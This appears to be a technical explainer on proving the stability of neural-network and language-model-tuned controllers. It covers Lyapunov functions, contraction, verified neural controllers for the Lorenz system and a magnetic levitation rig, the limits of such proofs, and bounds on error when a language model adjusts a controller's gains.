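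GIFT does not exclude oscillation, because the policy learns to reproduce whatever the reference contains. This is useful if the best run is a regular gait, but if it includes jitter, the substitute reward favours the jitter too. The reward also doesn't correct timing, since two walkers that follow the reference ten steps apart both earn full reward. Young and Pugeault warn that convergence may be poor from starting states far from the reference, or where the reference passes through states that are hard to control.

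### How a Lyapunov function excludes cycles

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, like an energy. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every tick until the system reaches the equilibrium. This makes a cycle impossible, because V would have to return to its original value after one lap despite having fallen at every tick. If V is continuous and the runs stay in a bounded region where these conditions hold, every run converges to the equilibrium, which also rules out chaos.

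The fall has to be strict. A frictionless pendulum's energy never rises, but it never falls either, so the pendulum swings forever.

For the loop with one tick of delay, the squared error is not a Lyapunov function, because it rises whenever the error passes through zero and overshoots. A function of two successive errors works better:

V(k) = x(k)² − x(k)·x(k−1) + g·x(k−1)²

For small errors, where tanh(x) ≈ x, substituting the loop's equation gives V(k+1) = g·V(k). V is positive away from zero if g is above 1/4, so it proves stability for all gains between 1/4 and 1. At g = 1, V stays constant and the oscillation no longer dies out.

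With the full tanh response, the proof covers only part of the state space. At g = 0.8, V falls whenever the earlier error, x(k−1), is at most 3.5 in magnitude. But if the error has just gone from 4 to 8, V rises from 44.8 to 45.4 at the next tick.

A run could leave a region while V is still falling, so showing that V falls throughout the region isn't enough. The usual remedy is to use all states with V below some limit. Here V is at least 6.7 wherever x(k−1) has a magnitude of 3.5 or more. A run that starts with V below 6.7 therefore stays where V falls and must settle. This covers any start with two equal errors of up to 2.8. The loop also settles from larger errors, so the failure of one candidate V does not prove that the loop oscillates.

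### Contraction

Contraction is defined by the distance between two runs rather than the distance from one run to an equilibrium. A loop is contracting in a region if, by some measure of distance, the gap between any two runs there shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per tick. For example, in the tanh elbow without delay, with g = 0.5 and errors of up to 1, every gap shrinks by at least 21 per cent per tick.

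Contraction also rules out cycles, because it requires the gap between any two runs to shrink. Two runs at different points on the same cycle would be just as far apart after each lap. If runs can't leave the region, they all converge to a single equilibrium, whose position doesn't have to be known in advance. Under a periodic command, they all converge to the same periodic response, like the maze agents' memories.

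Contraction is therefore suitable for holding still or following a command, but too strict for a robot that walks at its own rhythm.

The right distance measure is often hard to find. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) represents it with a neural network and gives the first formally verified measure of this kind for a pendulum with a neural controller. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains the controller and the measure together.

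### A controller with a machine-checked proof

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) search for a controller and its Lyapunov function V at the same time. Each is a neural network with one hidden layer of 80 tanh units. They subtract each network's value at the target from its output, so both the control and V are exactly zero there.

In one example, the controller has to bring the chaotic Lorenz system to rest at an equilibrium that is unstable without control. Hu and colleagues first fit a model to 300 measurements. They assume they know which terms can appear in the equations, but not the coefficients.

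Training then adjusts both networks on sampled states. The loss is positive wherever V is too small or does not fall fast enough. To find the worst violations, a search moves some samples in the direction that increases the loss. It adds the violations it finds to the training data. When the search finds no more violations, a program called dReal checks the states between the samples.

dReal divides the state space into boxes and calculates bounds that hold throughout each box. Suppose it must confirm that x² − x + 0.75 is positive for x between 1 and 2. It combines the smallest possible x² (1) with the largest possible x (2) and gets a lower bound of −0.25, which is inconclusive. After splitting the interval at 1.5, the same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.25 and 1, which confirm the claim. If a box still fails when it is too small to split further, dReal returns it, and training continues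 with new samples from there.

This method fails very close to the target, where both V and its rate of change approach zero. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the target from the check and analyse it separately. They linearise the loop, confirm that the eigenvalues are stable, and use the curvature of the equations to estimate how far from the target the linear result holds. In scaled units, the excluded ball had a radius of 0.1 in the Lorenz example, and the local result held out to a radius of 0.83. In a second example, a magnet that holds up an iron ball, the radii were 0.04 and 0.062.

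The local step is weaker than the rest of the proof because Hu and colleagues use the largest curvature found at sampled points rather than a proven upper bound. Their argument also needs that bound to hold slightly outside the ball they sampled. The true curvature would have to be about eight times the estimate to invalidate the Lorenz result, but only about 1.5 times to invalidate the magnet result.

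Other methods improve the checking step. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses α,β-CROWN, a program that calculates upper and lower bounds on a network's output. On the systems the team could verify, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) works in discrete time, as most learned policies do. Two of its network designs make V positive by construction, so the program only has to check that V falls. The paper certifies controllers for a pendulum and a path-tracking task.

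### What a proof leaves out

The certified region can be small compared with the states that matter. Hu and colleagues' proof for the Lorenz system holds only within a box that extends one unit from the target in each variable. Without control, the system moves chaotically around two points, at about (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27), and most of that motion is outside the box. For the magnet, the box includes only gaps within 1.5 millimetres of the ball's 7-millimetre target.

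A proof may also leave out a small set of states around the target. Li and colleagues do this, as do Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who explain that their check can establish practical stability, meaning that runs end up close to the target, but not convergence to it. A small oscillation could remain inside the excluded set. For example, at g = 1.001 the delayed tanh loop has a stable cycle with an amplitude of only 0.06, so a proof that ignores errors below 0.1 could not rule it out.

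The model of the plant may also differ from the real plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability benchmark for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. A small neural network that approximates the quadrotor's motion replaces the usual equations, so a successful proof applies to that network. If the measurement errors have a known limit, a stricter version of Hu and colleagues' conditions covers every model consistent with the data, but not a load that was absent during the measurements.

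Delay creates a similar gap. The hand-made proof above holds for a gain of 0.8 and one tick of delay, but with two ticks the same policy oscillates. Hu and colleagues' continuous-time proofs assume that the controller reacts immediately, so they cover neither latency nor a slow sampling rate. In a sampled loop, a proof can cover a fixed delay by including commands that have been issued but not yet applied in the state, but this makes the proof harder. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) reports that scalable general stability conditions are still unavailable for large networks of connected systems with delays.

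The number of state variables is the main practical obstacle. Both examples from Hu and colleagues have three, and the quadrotor in the competition has six. If a program divides each variable's range into ten parts, three variables give 1,000 boxes. An arm with seven joints and three ticks of command delay has 35 variables and would give 10³⁵ boxes. Real checkers split the ranges only where necessary, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still lists the rapid growth in computation as an open problem.

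Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, reduce the computation needed by using a ReLU network for V. The network divides the state space into regions where V is linear, so the program can confirm that V is positive by checking only the corners of each region. They also prove that checking a Lyapunov function of this kind is co-NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can do this quickly in every case, although many cases may be easy.

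### Language models that set a controller's parameters

Large language models respond too slowly and unpredictably to move a robot's joints directly. Some designs instead let the model adjust the target, limits or gains of a fast conventional controller every few seconds or minutes. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) proposes a template for proving that such a system is stable.

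Let θ* be the ideal parameters and θ* + δ the parameters the model returns. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ, the model's error changes the command by at most L·|δ|. The template also requires the loop with ideal parameters to be input-to-state stable, meaning that a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded deviation and that the loop converges when there is no disturbance. The system then ends up within a distance of its target that grows with the model's error and the time between calls.

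Suppose a model sets the target angle of a robot arm every 10 seconds and takes 2 seconds to answer. Its answers are off by up to 2 degrees, and the ideal target moves by half a degree per second. When a new answer arrives, the previous one is based on information 12 seconds old, which adds as much as 6 degrees of error. A fast arm therefore stays within about 8 degrees of the ideal target. With 30 seconds between calls, that limit rises to about 18 degrees.

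Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each application still has to establish the assumptions. They identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the central open problem for language models in control loops. The model's error is particularly hard to bound because the template limits it only with a certain probability. If 1 per cent of answers exceed the limit and the model answers every 10 seconds, the error exceeds the limit 3.6 times an hour on average.

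The guarantee allows oscillation even when the error stays within its limit. Suppose the ideal gain for the delayed tanh loop is 0.8 and the model returns 1.1. The command then differs from the ideal command by less than 0.3, and the loop's error stays bounded, but the loop oscillates with amplitude 0.64. In Du and Chan's design, a safety filter checks the model's outputs before the controller uses them. A filter that rejects gains above 0.9 would prevent this oscillation, but only while the delay stays at one tick.
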